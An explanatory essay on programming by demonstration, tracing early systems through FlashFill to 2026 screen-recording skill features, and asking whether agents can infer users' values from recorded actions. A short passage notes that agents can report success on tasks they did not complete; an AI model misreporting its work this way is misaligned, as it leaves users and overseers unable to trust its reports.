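# Programming by Demonstration: Can an Agent Learn a User's Values by Watching?

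## What a demonstration is and what it might carry

Programming by demonstration (PbD) is a way of teaching a computer a task by performing it. The user does the task once or a few times, and the system records what happens and infers a procedure it can apply to new cases. David C. Smith wrote the first such system, Pygmalion, in 1975. In the introduction to *Watch What I Do* (1993), a collection of the field's early work, Allen Cypher gave the usual reason for wanting such a system, which is that knowing how to do a task on a computer should be enough to create a program that does it.

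Researchers built many PbD systems over the following decades, but few reached wide use. In 2026 the idea came back as a way to teach AI agents, meaning language models that operate software on someone's behalf. OpenAI released a recording feature for its agent Codex on 18 June, according to the blog post *Record and Replay* (2026), and Anthropic followed in July with one for Claude, which Android Authority covered in *Forget prompts* (2026). OpenAI's help page for its feature, *Record & Replay*, recommends recording for work that "depends on your preferences". This promises more than saving clicks, because it implies that an agent can learn something about what a person wants by watching what the person does.

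A demonstration is a record of the situations a person met while performing a task and the actions they took in each. The record needs both, since a click on "Book" means little without the list of flights that was on the screen. A procedure is the steps of a task, their order and the conditions under which each applies. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in each situation, and it can be stored in the weights of a neural network, in code or in written instructions. A demonstration covers only a handful of the situations a policy has to cover, so the rest of the policy must come from another source, which might be a programmer's default assumptions, further examples, the user's corrections or a language model's background knowledge.

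### Macros, examples and prompts

PbD is most similar to the macro recorder, which stores keystrokes and mouse clicks and replays them exactly. Cypher thought macros were too literal for most repetitive work. For example, someone who records selecting cells A1 to A15 in a spreadsheet probably meant to select this month's sales by employee. Once the department hires another person, those figures run to A16, but the macro still selects A1 to A15. A PbD system tries to recover the description the user had in mind, such as "every row above the total". In the introduction to *Your Wish Is My Command* (2001), Henry Lieberman called generalizing from the recorded case to others the central problem of the field.

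The name "programming by example" is more confusing, because the early literature used it for the same thing. Halbert (1984), in *Programming by Example*, described a system that records a user's actions and repeats them, and called the principle "Do What I Did". After a 1992 workshop at Apple, the contributors to Cypher's book switched to "demonstration" because newcomers understood that word sooner. "Programming by example" now usually means that the user supplies results, such as the first few rows of a finished table, and the system looks for a program that produces them, whereas in PbD the user supplies actions. A traveller could give examples by handing over last year's tickets, or a demonstration by booking a flight while software records the screen. The demonstration also contains the search terms, the filters and the flights the traveller passed over.

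A demonstration shows an agent the actions and leaves it to work out the request, while a written prompt does the reverse. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. Its system, Alloy, turns recorded web browsing into an editable chart of subtasks, each carried out by a language-model agent. Twelve participants each did three web tasks, one by demonstrating to Alloy, one by prompting an agent and one by assembling the workflow by hand. They got a satisfactory result at the first attempt in 9 of 12 cases with Alloy, 7 with prompts and 10 by hand. These differences are weak evidence with so few participants, and prompting did better than demonstrating on one of the tasks. The participants' ratings differed more clearly. On the two harder tasks, they rated their overall experience 6.13 out of 7 with Alloy and 4.00 with prompting.

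One participant explained the appeal by saying that when you demonstrate, "there's some personal value judgment involved", and that the AI can imitate it. Demonstrating surely does involve value judgment, but it is harder to establish that the AI can imitate that judgment, as a single flight booking shows.

### One booking and the rules that fit it

A search returns two flights. Flight A costs £180, stops once and arrives at 14:00. Flight B costs £240, is direct and arrives at 11:00. The user books flight B, and an agent has a complete recording of the booking.

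A month later the user asks the agent to book the same trip. The options are flight C, which is direct and arrives at 15:00, and flight D, which stops once and arrives at 11:30. Both cost £200, neither is on flight A's airline, and flight C is at the top of the list. At least four rules fit the original booking, but they lead to different choices for the new one.

| Rule the agent might infer | Why it fits the booking of flight B | What it implies for the new trip |
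|---|---|---|
| The user prefers direct flights | B is direct, A stops once | Book C |
| The user must arrive before noon | B arrives at 11:00, A at 14:00 | Book D |
| The user dislikes A's airline | B is on another airline | No guidance |
| The user clicked the first result | B was at the top of the list | Book C |

Some arithmetic makes the gap plain. Let *d* be the sum in pounds that the user would pay to avoid a stop, *t* the sum the user would pay to arrive before noon, and *a* the sum the user would pay to avoid A's airline. If the user compared the flights at all, then paying £60 more for flight B implies only that

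*d* + *t* + *a* ≥ 60.

On the new trip the prices are equal and the airlines make no difference, so flight C is better when *d* is larger than *t*, and flight D is better when *t* is larger than *d*. The agent can't determine from the inequality which is larger. A user with *d* = 80 and zero for the rest books flight B, as does a user with *t* = 80 and zero for the rest, but on the new trip the first wants flight C and the second wants flight D.

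The sum assumes that a person's concerns add up. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, made the same assumption in a flight-booking game where each flight has eight features and the player acting as the customer has a hidden weight for each. In one example, the customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is expensive. From the choice alone, a model would guess that the customer likes JetBlue and perhaps likes expensive flights. The wording points to the airline and leaves open whether the customer would still rather pay less. A model that used the customer's words as evidence about preferences was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated the words only as descriptions of an action. A silent screen recording contains no such words. More bookings would rule out some combinations of weights, but theorists have proved that even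 a complete record of behaviour fits many different sets of values.

### Steps, conditions and reasons

A demonstration of booking flight B might convey the steps of the task, when those steps apply, or the reasons behind them. An agent can learn one of these and miss the others.

The recording contains the steps of opening the travel site, entering the airports and the date, looking through the results, selecting a flight and paying. The agent still has to interpret some of them. The date was a placeholder that should change on every run, and the user picked the flight for a characteristic it had. Halbert separated these two cases and found that picking by characteristic causes the most trouble, because the user searches by eye and never communicates the rule behind the search.

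Conditions are harder to learn from a demonstration. Perhaps this user pays extra only on work trips, or only when the difference is under £100. A single recording follows a single path, as Cypher observed, so it doesn't show what the user would have done in other circumstances. Cypher called the way people decide between paths "almost always a hidden mental process". Lieberman similarly complained that much of the field's work concerned how to do something, even though when to do it is equally important.

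Reasons are what the user was trying to achieve. Suppose the trip was for a monthly meeting at 12:30, and the user hates to keep people waiting. The user chose flight B to arrive on time, and it happened to be direct. The agent, however, has inferred a preference for direct flights. It opens the right site, enters the right airports and the new date, selects flight C and pays with the right card, but the user lands two and a half hours after the meeting began. Checking the agent against the original demonstration would not have exposed the mistake, because the mistaken rule and the true one both choose flight B over flight A. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own system, Alloy, which mainly captures how people carry out actions and leaves out the context that would reveal why those actions are appropriate.

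The reasons behind a choice can include both preferences and values. A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another in a given kind of situation. A value is what a person holds to be important across situations. It explains particular preferences and can be a reason to revise them. This definition of a value follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), for whom values transcend specific actions and situations and serve as standards for judging them. Our traveller prefers morning arrivals on meeting days, and the value behind that preference is something like consideration for other people's time. If the meeting moves to the evening, the value doesn't change, but the preference for flight B no longer applies and the traveller may as well save £60. An agent that had learned only the preference would keep paying for early flights.

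How much this difference should matter to people who build AI systems is a live dispute. Preferences are attractive to work with because choices reveal them, and choices are easy to record. Economists speak of "revealed preferences", and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces to that tradition the habit of training language models on people's preferences as a substitute for their values. The objections come from several directions:

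- Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, notes that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices people actually face, and that people adapt what they want to their circumstances.
- Klingefjord and colleagues (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, point out that preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options. A traveller who did not know that flight A's stop lasts four hours might have chosen differently on learning it.
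- *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that the standard method of training on human feedback handles a deep moral commitment and a passing taste in the same way.

Preferences are still useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things even though it is the wrong thing to aim at. This seems the most useful way to think about a demonstration too. Booking flight B is evidence about what the traveller values. The difficulty is that many different values could explain the choice.

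### Why people would rather show than tell

Often the traveller should just say "I need to be there before noon". But a good deal of what people know about their own work is hard to put into words, and some of it they don't notice that they know. *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge* (Miton and DeDeo, 2022) starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell".

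Sullivan and colleagues (2014) measured how much experts leave out when they teach. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, they filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They compared transcripts of the teaching with a list of 46 steps, which they had compiled from detailed interviews with other surgeons. On average the experts left out 51% of the action steps and 73% of the decision steps. Structured interviews raised the share of steps that experts described from 44% to 66%, which still left out a third. The sample is small, with three experts and five decision steps, but the pattern is relevant to PbD. A camera pointed at the surgeon's hands would recover many of the missing actions but much less of the missing decisions, because it would show only which option the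 surgeon chose.

*UI-Mate* (2026), which describes an agent that operates desktop software, lists internal tools, personal conventions and the order in which steps must be done as things a model cannot be expected to know beforehand. Few people would think to write down that they file one particular supplier's invoices in a separate folder.

The case for demonstration is good as far as actions go, but a watcher would also need tacit knowledge to read the demonstration correctly. Miton and DeDeo distinguish imitation, which copies someone's actions, from emulation, which copies the product of those actions. They argue that both require knowing which features matter and which are incidental, and that this knowledge is itself part of the expertise. Someone new to the violin does not learn to play by watching an orchestra. They add that some parts of an expert's skill are used so rarely that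 even a diligent observer may never see them. Anthropic seems to have met this problem in practice, since its help page, *How to create custom skills*, advises users to talk while recording and explain how they choose between two options.

Broadly, an agent can either copy a demonstration or interpret it. Copying means doing what the person would probably have done in each situation, so the agent may also pick up accidents in the recording. Interpreting means working out what the person was trying to achieve and acting on that. This can reach cases unlike anything in the recording, but it needs assumptions about why people act as they do, and these have to come from outside the recording. When does either method also pass on the values behind the behaviour? If it did so for the traveller, the agent would book flight D for the monthly meeting and go back to the cheap afternoon flight once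 the meeting moved to the evening.

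## How early systems turned recorded actions into programs

The builders of early PbD systems had to decide how to generalize recorded actions to new names, files or numbers. They described their approaches in Cypher's *Watch What I Do* and later in Lieberman's *Your Wish Is My Command*. Some had the user spell out the general rule. Others wrote software that guessed the rule, and then had to decide what should happen when the guess was wrong.

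### Working out one case on the screen

Programmers using Smith's Pygmalion defined a function by working through one case while the system recorded each step. The system made no guesses. Smith illustrates this in *Pygmalion* with the factorial function, which multiplies a whole number by all the smaller ones down to 1. The user picks a number, say 6, and drags it into boxes on the screen that compare, subtract and multiply. When the recording runs out, the system stops and prompts the user for the next step, so the user can run an unfinished program and fill in the gaps as they come up.

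A program for factorials has to check whether it has reached 1. Someone working on paper can see that 6 is not 1 and wouldn't bother to check, but a Pygmalion user had to make the comparison explicitly, or the finished program would lack it. Smith conceded that foreseeing such branches takes an experienced programmer, which conflicted with the hope of opening programming to more people. Lieberman's system Tinker removed some of this burden. When the program could not handle an input, Tinker prompted the user for a test that would distinguish the new case from the old ones. Smith also called Pygmalion a toy, with some justification, since on a machine with 64 kilobytes of memory it could compute the factorial of 3 but not of 4.

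Smith and Cypher later took a different approach to conditions in KidSim, a tool they started at Apple for children to make their own simulations. It went on sale as Stagecast Creator and lasted until 2014. Each rule is a pair of pictures showing the scene before and after an action. A child shows a character on some grass and drags it one square to the right, and the character then walks across the field until it meets a rock. It stops there because no rule begins with a picture of a rock. The child adds a second rule for that scene, in which the character goes up and over. The child therefore specifies the condition by demonstrating the action, and a missing case is easy to spot. But this works only if everything relevant is in the picture, and in an office the circumstance that matters is often not on the screen.

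### Which object did the user mean?

Halbert built SmallStar between 1980 and 1984 as a working imitation of the Xerox Star, an office computer whose users moved icons with a mouse. When a user points at an icon, the software can record which icon it was but not why the user chose it. *SmallStar* gives the example of a user who sees three files listed, A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS, and deletes the first and last. The user may have meant to delete every file ending in ".BAS", every file beginning with A, or only files that do both, and all three rules delete the same two files from this list.

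The recording lacks what Halbert called a data description, a specification of which object the program should use each time it runs. More demonstrations may not supply it. If the user deletes A.BAS in one demonstration and A1.BAS in another, the same three rules still fit. A file to which the rules apply differently would help. If the list had contained B.BAS, deleting it would have left only the first rule, and keeping it would have ruled out the first rule. But users have no particular reason to come across such a file while recording.

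Halbert concluded that software could not read the user's mind, and left inference out of SmallStar. The system gives each object a default description and lets the user change it. Icons always get a description by name, so if the user records moving a document called "Treaty" out of a folder called "Negotiations", the program will look for "Treaty" on every run. A user who meant the first document in the folder, or any document, or one to be picked at the time, can select that from a menu, though the menu holds only the descriptions Halbert thought of. An earlier version asked for the description during the recording, which Halbert found distracting and intrusive. In informal trials, five users mostly managed to record a task, sometimes with a little coaching.

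The possibilities multiply quickly even for simple objects. Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby, in *Characterizing PBD Systems*, consider a user who is drawing an arch out of rectangles. The last pillar is 40 pixels wide and 120 high, and it stands inside a square 120 pixels wide. Its width could be any of the following:

- 40 pixels
- a third of its own height
- a third of the width of the square
- the width of the first pillar
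- the width of whatever the user drew two commands earlier

All of these give 40 for the present drawing but may give different values for the next one. Cypher and colleagues show how plausible rules of thumb, such as preferring relationships within one object to relationships between objects, would lead a system to choose a third of the pillar's height. A person who knows what an arch is would be more likely to guess that the two pillars should match.

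### Guessing the rule and showing the guess

Myers's Peridot, finished in 1987, let people design menus, scroll bars and other parts of a user interface by drawing them. It used about 60 rules to guess what a drawing implied. If the user drew one rectangle roughly centred inside another, Peridot asked whether it should stay centred. If the user placed the first two items of a list in a menu, Peridot asked whether the rest should follow. Myers reports in *Peridot* that the first guess about how two objects were related was right about 80% of the time, and that the right guess was almost always among the first three. He attributed this to the narrow domain, since interfaces contain only a few kinds of arrangement. In an informal test, ten people, half of them non-programmers, could create a menu of their own design unaided after about an hour and a half of guided instruction.

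Peridot's users had to answer many questions, including about eight for each mouse interaction they defined. Cypher designed Eager to ask none. It ran in the background of HyperCard, Apple's program for making stacks of linked cards, and compared each new action with earlier ones. Suppose the user is copying the subject lines of messages into a numbered list. After two messages, Eager has recorded the user typing "1." and then "2.", and making the same selection on two consecutive cards. An icon appears, and Eager highlights in green the action it predicts next. The user confirms the prediction by taking that action or corrects it by taking a different one. Clicking the icon makes Eager finish the list.

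Cypher's *Eager* describes a test of the system with seven people who had received no instructions. They performed 17 of 21 tasks correctly, and Eager found the pattern in all 17. All seven were uncomfortable when it took over, so Cypher had Eager save a copy of the user's work and added a mode that paused before each action. The discomfort was reasonable, because the green highlighting shows the next step but not where the program will stop. A program that the user expects to empty one folder might empty the whole disk. Eager also could not handle tasks in which some steps depended on the user's judgement. Cypher's example was deleting the names of people who are no longer friends, where the deletions may well follow a pattern but the software has no record of the friendships.

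### Keeping every program that fits

Peridot and Eager each proposed one interpretation at a time. SMARTedit, a text editor for repetitive changes, kept all the interpretations that fitted the examples. *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2001) describes the method, which centres on the version space, the set of all candidate programs that agree with every example so far.

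The system begins by turning the demonstration into a series of states. A state consists of the text, the position of the cursor, the contents of the clipboard and any selected text. SMARTedit ignores the keystrokes between two states, so a typing error that the user corrects along the way does no harm. A hypothesis *h* is a function that takes one state and returns the next. If the state before an action is *i* and the state after it is *o*, the hypothesis fits when *h*(*i*) = *o*. For a set of hypotheses *H* and a set of examples *D*, the version space is

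VS = { *h* in *H* : *h*(*i*) = *o* for every pair (*i*, *o*) in *D* }.

A new example can remove hypotheses from this set but never add any.

Suppose a user is deleting the phone numbers from a list of addresses. The first entry is "Ann Lee, 4 Mill Road Tel 555 0101". The user moves the cursor from the start of the line to just before "Tel", which starts at column 22, and deletes the rest of the line. The second entry is "Robert Hughes, 17 Road End Tel 555 0102". Here are three hypotheses about where the user was moving the cursor.

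| Hypothesis | Cursor in the first entry | Cursor in the second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Move to column 22 | Just before "Tel" | In the middle of "Road" |
| Move past the next "Road" and the space after it | Just before "Tel" | Just before "End" |
| Move to just before the next "Tel" | Just before "Tel" | Just before "Tel" |

After the first demonstration, all three hypotheses are in the version space. In the second, the user again moves to just before "Tel", which contradicts the first two hypotheses and leaves the third. A real version space would also contain similar hypotheses, such as "move to just before the next capital T", which gives the same result as the third until the list reaches a name with a capital T, such as Mrs Taylor.

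Listing every possible program would take far too long, so Lau and colleagues build large version spaces out of small ones. A union pools alternatives. The space of cursor movements, for example, is the union of movements that search for a string and movements to a given row and column. A join combines parts that belong together, so a row hypothesis and a column hypothesis make a position, and a sequence of actions makes a program. If a program has three steps with 100 hypotheses for each, there are a million possible programs, but software that can check each step separately needs to store only 300 hypotheses. However, checking steps separately can let in programs that make no sense, such as one that pastes before anything has been cut.

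The system can also act before it has narrowed the set to one. Each hypothesis has a probability, which starts from a value set by the designers. To predict the result for a new state *i*, SMARTedit applies all the surviving hypotheses and adds up the probabilities of those that agree:

P(*o*) = the sum of P(*h*) over every *h* for which *h*(*i*) = *o*.

This amounts to a weighted vote, and the weights matter a good deal. Lau and colleagues give the example of a user deleting the comments from a web page, where the first comment happened to follow the word "sample". SMARTedit inferred that the user was searching for "ample", so its first guess for the second comment was the end of the word "example", with a probability of 36%. The correct place came second, at 26%. The designers had made search strings of exactly five characters the most probable, and "ample" has five, while the marker that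 opens a comment has four. After the user corrected the mistake, SMARTedit found the third comment with a probability of 93%.

For 18 of 30 test tasks, SMARTedit needed only one or two worked cases before its program was right on all the remaining cases. The worst task took 19 because two rival hypotheses agreed on every case until the nineteenth, which was irregular. Three cases would have been enough if the irregular one had come earlier, so a varied set of demonstrations can be more useful than a long one.

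A standard bound in learning theory shows how much of this success came from the designers' assumptions. Suppose we want to be confident, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, that any program still in the version space is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of new cases. It is enough to have *m* examples, where

*m* > (1/*ε*) (ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*))

and |*H*| is the number of candidate programs. With 1,000 candidates, an error of at most 10% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 100 examples. The bound allows for the worst case, so fewer will often do. Still, the users Lau and colleagues studied did not want to give more than one or two. To manage with so few, SMARTedit's designers had to choose well which programs to include and which to try first.

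### What a ranking assumes

The best-known descendant of this approach is FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013. In this modern form of programming by example, the user types the desired output for a row or two, and Excel fills in the rest of the column. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the small programming language behind it, which has restricted forms of pattern matching, conditionals and loops. The algorithm finds all the programs in this language that fit each example, keeps those that fit all of the examples, and ranks them.

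If a user changes "Ada Lovelace" to "A. Lovelace", more than one program fits the example. One takes the first letter of the first name, adds a full stop and copies the surname. Another writes "A." in front of every surname. Given "Grace Hopper", the first produces "G. Hopper" and the second produces "A. Hopper". The example doesn't favour either program, so the choice depends on the ranking.

FlashFill first ranked programs with a hand-made version of Occam's razor, which prefers simpler programs. Singh and Gulwani replaced it with a ranking learned from past tasks. Microsoft's patent *Ranking for inductive synthesis of string transformations* outlines how the software takes training tasks with several examples each, derives positive and negative cases from them, and learns a function that scores how likely a piece of a program is to be the right one. Singh and Gulwani tested this on more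 than 175 tasks from help forums and the Excel product team. The average number of examples needed fell from 4.17 to 1.48, and they say the learned ranking was pivotal in making FlashFill usable for millions of people.

A ranking is an assumption about what users usually want. The learned ranking was a better assumption because it drew on more users' tasks, not because the system knew more about the current user. Someone who wanted "A." in front of every surname would still get the wrong column and have to give another example. The choice of language is also an assumption. *FlashFill++*, by Cambronero, Gulwani and colleagues, describes restricting the search to a small, carefully designed language as a key strategy in the field. The system cannot find a program that the language cannot express, however many examples the user gives.

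### Ranking or asking

The alternative is to ask the user, which gives evidence about that particular person that a ranking can't provide. But Cypher and colleagues warn that direct questions can be obtrusive, and hard to phrase so that people understand what they are agreeing to. "Should this rectangle stay centred?" is easy enough to understand, but a question about which of five descriptions of a pillar's width the user had in mind is much harder.

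Several designers looked for something in between. SmallStar's editable defaults let users ignore the question until a program went wrong. Eager posed the question by previewing its guess as a highlighted button. Lantern, a system by Barbara Staudt Lerner, went furthest by carrying out its best guess without asking and dropping the guess if the user undid the result. The best approach surely depends on how serious a mistake would be. A wrong column in a spreadsheet is visible and quick to undo, so it's fine for the system to rank its guesses and the user to glance at the result, but the same method would be a poor way to buy plane tickets.

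The software should ask our user whether "Tel" or a capital T marks the phone number only when the two rules give different results, as they do at Mrs Taylor's entry. Version spaces make this possible because they let the software detect when its remaining hypotheses disagree. Lau and colleagues added an interface to SMARTedit that chose between offering a guess and requesting another demonstration. But a user who confirms a previewed step has endorsed the procedure only for that case, and more than one value could still motivate it.

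Rankings could also have been tailored to each user. Cypher and colleagues imagined a mail program that recorded that its user treated messages from someone named Jean Miller as urgent. The PbD systems of 1993 could have produced a program that flagged those messages, but the preference would have stayed inside that program. None of the systems used such facts in its own guesses, so the next demonstration would have started from nothing.

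### Scripts in plain words

Users can clarify in words what is ambiguous in a demonstration. For example, a demonstration can't easily show that a user chose an object because it was *not* red. Turvy, another system from the 1993 collection, let users say so while they worked.

IBM's CoScripter recorded a person's actions on the web, such as a search for houses, as a bulleted list of steps in something close to ordinary English. This list was the program, so users could read it before running it, change it by editing the text and share it with colleagues. The steps followed no strict grammar, so the software had to guess what each line meant.

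SUGILITE, which Toby Li, Amos Azaria and Brad Myers built for Android phones in 2017, combined a spoken command with a demonstration. The user might ask it to order a cappuccino and then show it how in a coffee shop's app. SUGILITE compared the words of the command with the labels of the items the user tapped. Since "cappuccino" appeared in both, SUGILITE treated the drink as something that could vary between orders and looked in the same menu for alternatives. This addresses one part of Halbert's problem, because the command shows which choices the user cared about enough to name, but it doesn't help with choices the user made without mentioning them.

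### Why so few people used them

By 2008, researchers had been building PbD systems for more than thirty years, but Lau thought none had been widely adopted. In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) blames usability more than accuracy. The diagnosis draws on Lau's work on SMARTedit, CoScripter and Sheepdog, a system that learned to repair Windows computers from recordings of experts.

The first complaint is that these systems handled failure poorly. If a SMARTedit user made a mistake in a demonstration, or wanted something the system couldn't express, the version space could end up empty and the user had to start again. In CoScripter, one misread step could send a script off course, but the script would still report success, and few users were watching closely enough to notice. Correcting errors was also laborious. A Sheepdog user who spotted one had to record another demonstration and retrain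 the whole model.

Lau also found that people distrusted programs they could not understand. SMARTedit described making text bold as "set the CharWeight to 1". Sheepdog's model was a set of probabilities that nobody could inspect, and system administrators worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Even 99% accuracy is little comfort if an error can do that much damage. Early versions of Sheepdog also assumed that everything on the screen belonged to the task, so an unexpected instant message could disrupt them. For short jobs, automation often wasn't worth the trouble. SMARTedit users thought they could make a quick edit faster by hand than by switching to a separate editor, and some CoScripter users took longer to find the right script than to do the task.

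The evidence is mostly informal feedback on one researcher's systems, and the conclusion about adoption needs some qualification. *Learning by Demonstration for a Collaborative Planning Environment* (Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues, 2012) describes a PbD feature in planning software that the US Army uses widely, although the feature itself may not be widely used. FlashFill arrived a year later. Both were built into programs that people already had open, which fits Lau's point about the effort of switching.

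Language models have since eased several of these problems. They can turn a recording into readable instructions and accept corrections in ordinary language, so a user can write "use the total, not the subtotal" instead of recording the task again. The editable chart of subtasks in Li and colleagues' Alloy serves the same purpose. A model can also often recognize a stray click as a slip, or a pop-up message as an interruption, so these no longer have to break the program. Models also supply much of the general knowledge that Cypher and colleagues wanted for PbD, such as which words are days of the week, which are people's names, and probably that the pillars of an arch should match.

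The remaining problems are harder to fix with better language. An agent can still report success on a task it did not complete, and it may not follow instructions even when they are readable. Someone still has to supervise it when mistakes would be serious, which adds to the burden of automation that Lau's users were already weighing. A language model also has to choose among the interpretations that fit a demonstration, and unless it has been told something about the user, it assumes they mean what people usually mean. Many travellers dislike stopovers, so for flight B it would probably infer, wrongly, that the user prefers direct flights.

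## How a screen recording becomes instructions for an agent today

The agent in the flight example would make its wrong guess about direct flights while writing a skill, which is a folder containing a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts or reference documents. Anthropic introduced the format in 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, pointed out that any model able to read files should be able to use it, and OpenAI soon added skills to Codex and ChatGPT.

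Writing a skill leaves the model's weights unchanged. When the agent books the next trip, it has only the skill file, the new request and what it already knew, so anything the first booking revealed about the traveller must be saved in the skill's folder as text or, in some systems, as pictures. That information can be lost when the software records the booking, matches each click to what was on the screen, groups the actions into stages, decides which details will change next time or writes all this down.

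### What the two products record and keep

OpenAI's Record & Replay runs on Macs and was not available at launch in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland. The user starts a recording from the plugin menu in Codex, approves a permission request and performs the task. According to OpenAI, Codex observes the user's actions and the window content it needs until the user stops the recording. It then drafts a skill that covers when to use the workflow, what information the user must supply, what steps to follow and how to check the result. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Record & Replay*, calls the skill "inspectable, editable", and the user can ask Codex to refine it.

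To use the skill, the user opens a new conversation and supplies the values that have changed, such as the dates for a report. Codex can operate the screen as the user did, or get the same result without replaying the recorded steps, through browser actions or an installed plugin. This avoids the main weakness of macros, which fail when a button moves. It also means the agent may choose from a different list of flights, in a different order, from the one the traveller saw. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you* later covered the same feature in ChatGPT Work, where it suits office jobs such as a monthly expense report.

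Anthropic's version, which Android Authority reported on 21 July, is part of Cowork in the Claude desktop app for Mac. The user sends Claude a video of the screen along with their clicks, typing and, unless they mute the microphone, voice. A recording can last about ten minutes. Claude reviews it and proposes a skill, which the user can read before saving or dismissing it.

If the recording overlaps with a skill the user already has, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead of writing another, so a second demonstration can refine what Claude took from the first. For example, the traveller might record another booking and this time pick a flight that stops once but arrives early. Claude could use this evidence, which the first booking lacked, to replace the rule about direct flights.

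Anthropic does not keep the video or audio after Claude has built the skill. It saves a set of screenshots inside the task, and deleting the task removes them. OpenAI's help page at launch gave no retention period. Both companies warn users not to show passwords or other sensitive information, since a screen recorder captures everything visible. Discarding the recording is good for privacy, but it can leave the traveller unable to find out later why the agent keeps choosing direct flights. The skill will contain the rule and the screenshots may show the two flights, but a spoken remark about the monthly meeting will be lost unless Claude wrote it down.

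### Matching a click to the thing clicked

The companies' help pages describe the input and the output, but published research systems give a better idea of what has to happen in between. *Work2Skill* (2026), by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and several other institutions, describes the recording in the most detail. Its recorder collects screen video, mouse and keyboard events, and data from the accessibility tree, the structured description of on-screen controls that an operating system provides for screen readers.

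A click is recorded as a pair of coordinates, which may no longer point to the same control once the window moves. The recorder therefore searches the accessibility tree for the control whose area contains the click, favouring small interactive controls when several overlap. It can then log that the user clicked a push button called "Calendar". The match can fail if a program provides poor accessibility data or a menu disappears as soon as the user picks something from it. The recorder can flag uncertain cases for review.

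The recorder also has to put everything on one clock. It counts time from the first captured video frame, because that frame can come slightly after the user presses the button, and it adjusts for pauses. One entry in the log shows a left click on "Calendar" 3.908 seconds into the video, linked to an image from the same instant. The recorder saves more images around drags, scrolls, keyboard shortcuts and window changes. After an action, it waits for the screen to settle, by default until two samples in a row are stable, so that the image shows the result and not a half-loaded page.

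This design tracks the user's actions, but people make many of their decisions without taking any action. A traveller who spends half a minute comparing flights A and B without touching the mouse produces no event. The image taken when the traveller clicks will probably show both flights, so the agent can see the alternatives, but the hesitation is recorded only as a gap between two timestamps.

Cleaning up the log can remove more. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes BrowserBC, which turns records of web browsing into skills. (The title uses "behaviour cloning" loosely, since BrowserBC trains no model.) Its first stage filters out misclicks, idle waits, repeated attempts and anything else that did not advance the task. This is sensible for learning a procedure. But suppose the traveller opened the details of flight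 A, saw that the stop lasts four hours and went back to the list. A filter could easily drop that detour because it contributed nothing to booking flight B, although it is the best clue in the recording to why the traveller chose flight B.

### Grouping the actions into stages

The recordings behind *Work2Skill* average more than 30 actions each, though most last only a minute or two. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) tested whether receiving such actions in named groups helps an agent. The third author, Henry Lieberman, also built Tinker.

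In one of Xing and colleagues' examples, a user makes a slide's title bold and sets it in 36-point type. The recording has seven actions: click the title, select all, press Ctrl+B, click the font size menu, select all, type "36" and press Enter. Their software groups these actions under the subgoals of selecting the title, applying bold and setting the size. It finds the boundaries with fixed rules, such as starting a new group when the user moves to another part of the screen or switches from navigating to typing.

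They compared five conditions on 85 tasks in Google Slides:

- no demonstration, only the task description
- a flat numbered list of the actions
- the actions grouped into subgoals, with a type for each group, the conditions before and after it, and the values that could vary
- the groups and types alone
- the flat list with a type for each action

Forty-three of the tasks had vague descriptions, such as "make this slide look more professional", and the other 42 had precise ones. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, attempted every task three times in each condition, and a task counted as passed if at least two of the three attempts succeeded.

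The agent passed 33 of the 43 vague tasks (76.7%) with no demonstration, 37 (86.0%) with the flat list and 39 (90.7%) with grouped actions. The groups worked just as well without the extra conditions and values, and adding types to the flat list made no difference. On the precise tasks, the pass rate was between 85.7% and 88.1% in all five setups, so demonstrations did not help when the description already specified what to do.

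The samples are small, and the case for grouping is weaker than the averages suggest. The improvement from no demonstration to grouped actions is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it rests on six tasks that the agent also passed with the flat list. Grouped actions did better than the flat list because of two other tasks, making a slide look professional and making its title and subtitle consistent. The agent passed both without any demonstration, failed both with the flat list, and passed both with the groups. In the second task, Xing and colleagues explain, the flat list mixed title and subtitle steps, and the agent confused them. Grouping therefore seems worth doing, since it requires no extra work from the user, but its main benefit here was to avoid failures caused by a badly presented demonstration.

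Demonstrations helped with six tasks, including adding text to a slide whose layout had no text area, duplicating a slide, and adding a slide for questions at the end. For most of these, the model seems to have lacked knowledge of how to operate Google Slides. Xing and colleagues suggest that demonstrations let users show what "professional" means to them. Their test couldn't show whether this worked, because the automatic checker accepted any reasonable change. It required the same size and weight for the title and subtitle but didn't compare them with the demonstrator's choices.

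### Deciding what will change next time

The agent passed two of the precise tasks without a demonstration but failed them with every kind of demonstration, because it copied coordinates or colours from the recorded actions when it should have replaced them with ones that suited the task at hand.

To reuse a recording, the system must replace the specific items the user selected with descriptions of what to select. Halbert's SmallStar called these data descriptions and let the user pick them from a menu. Today a language model writes whichever description seems most plausible. If the user selected a flight, the description is a rule for choosing among flights.

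*Work2Skill* gives guidelines to the model that writes the skill. The model must read the task instruction first and treat the recording as fallible evidence. It should turn names, dates, routes and similar details into inputs taken from the new task, while keeping formulas, thresholds, quantities, the order of steps and the rules for selecting things. Under another guideline, a recording of someone changing a setting shows the agent how the setting works but does not permit the agent to make a lasting change that the task did not call for.

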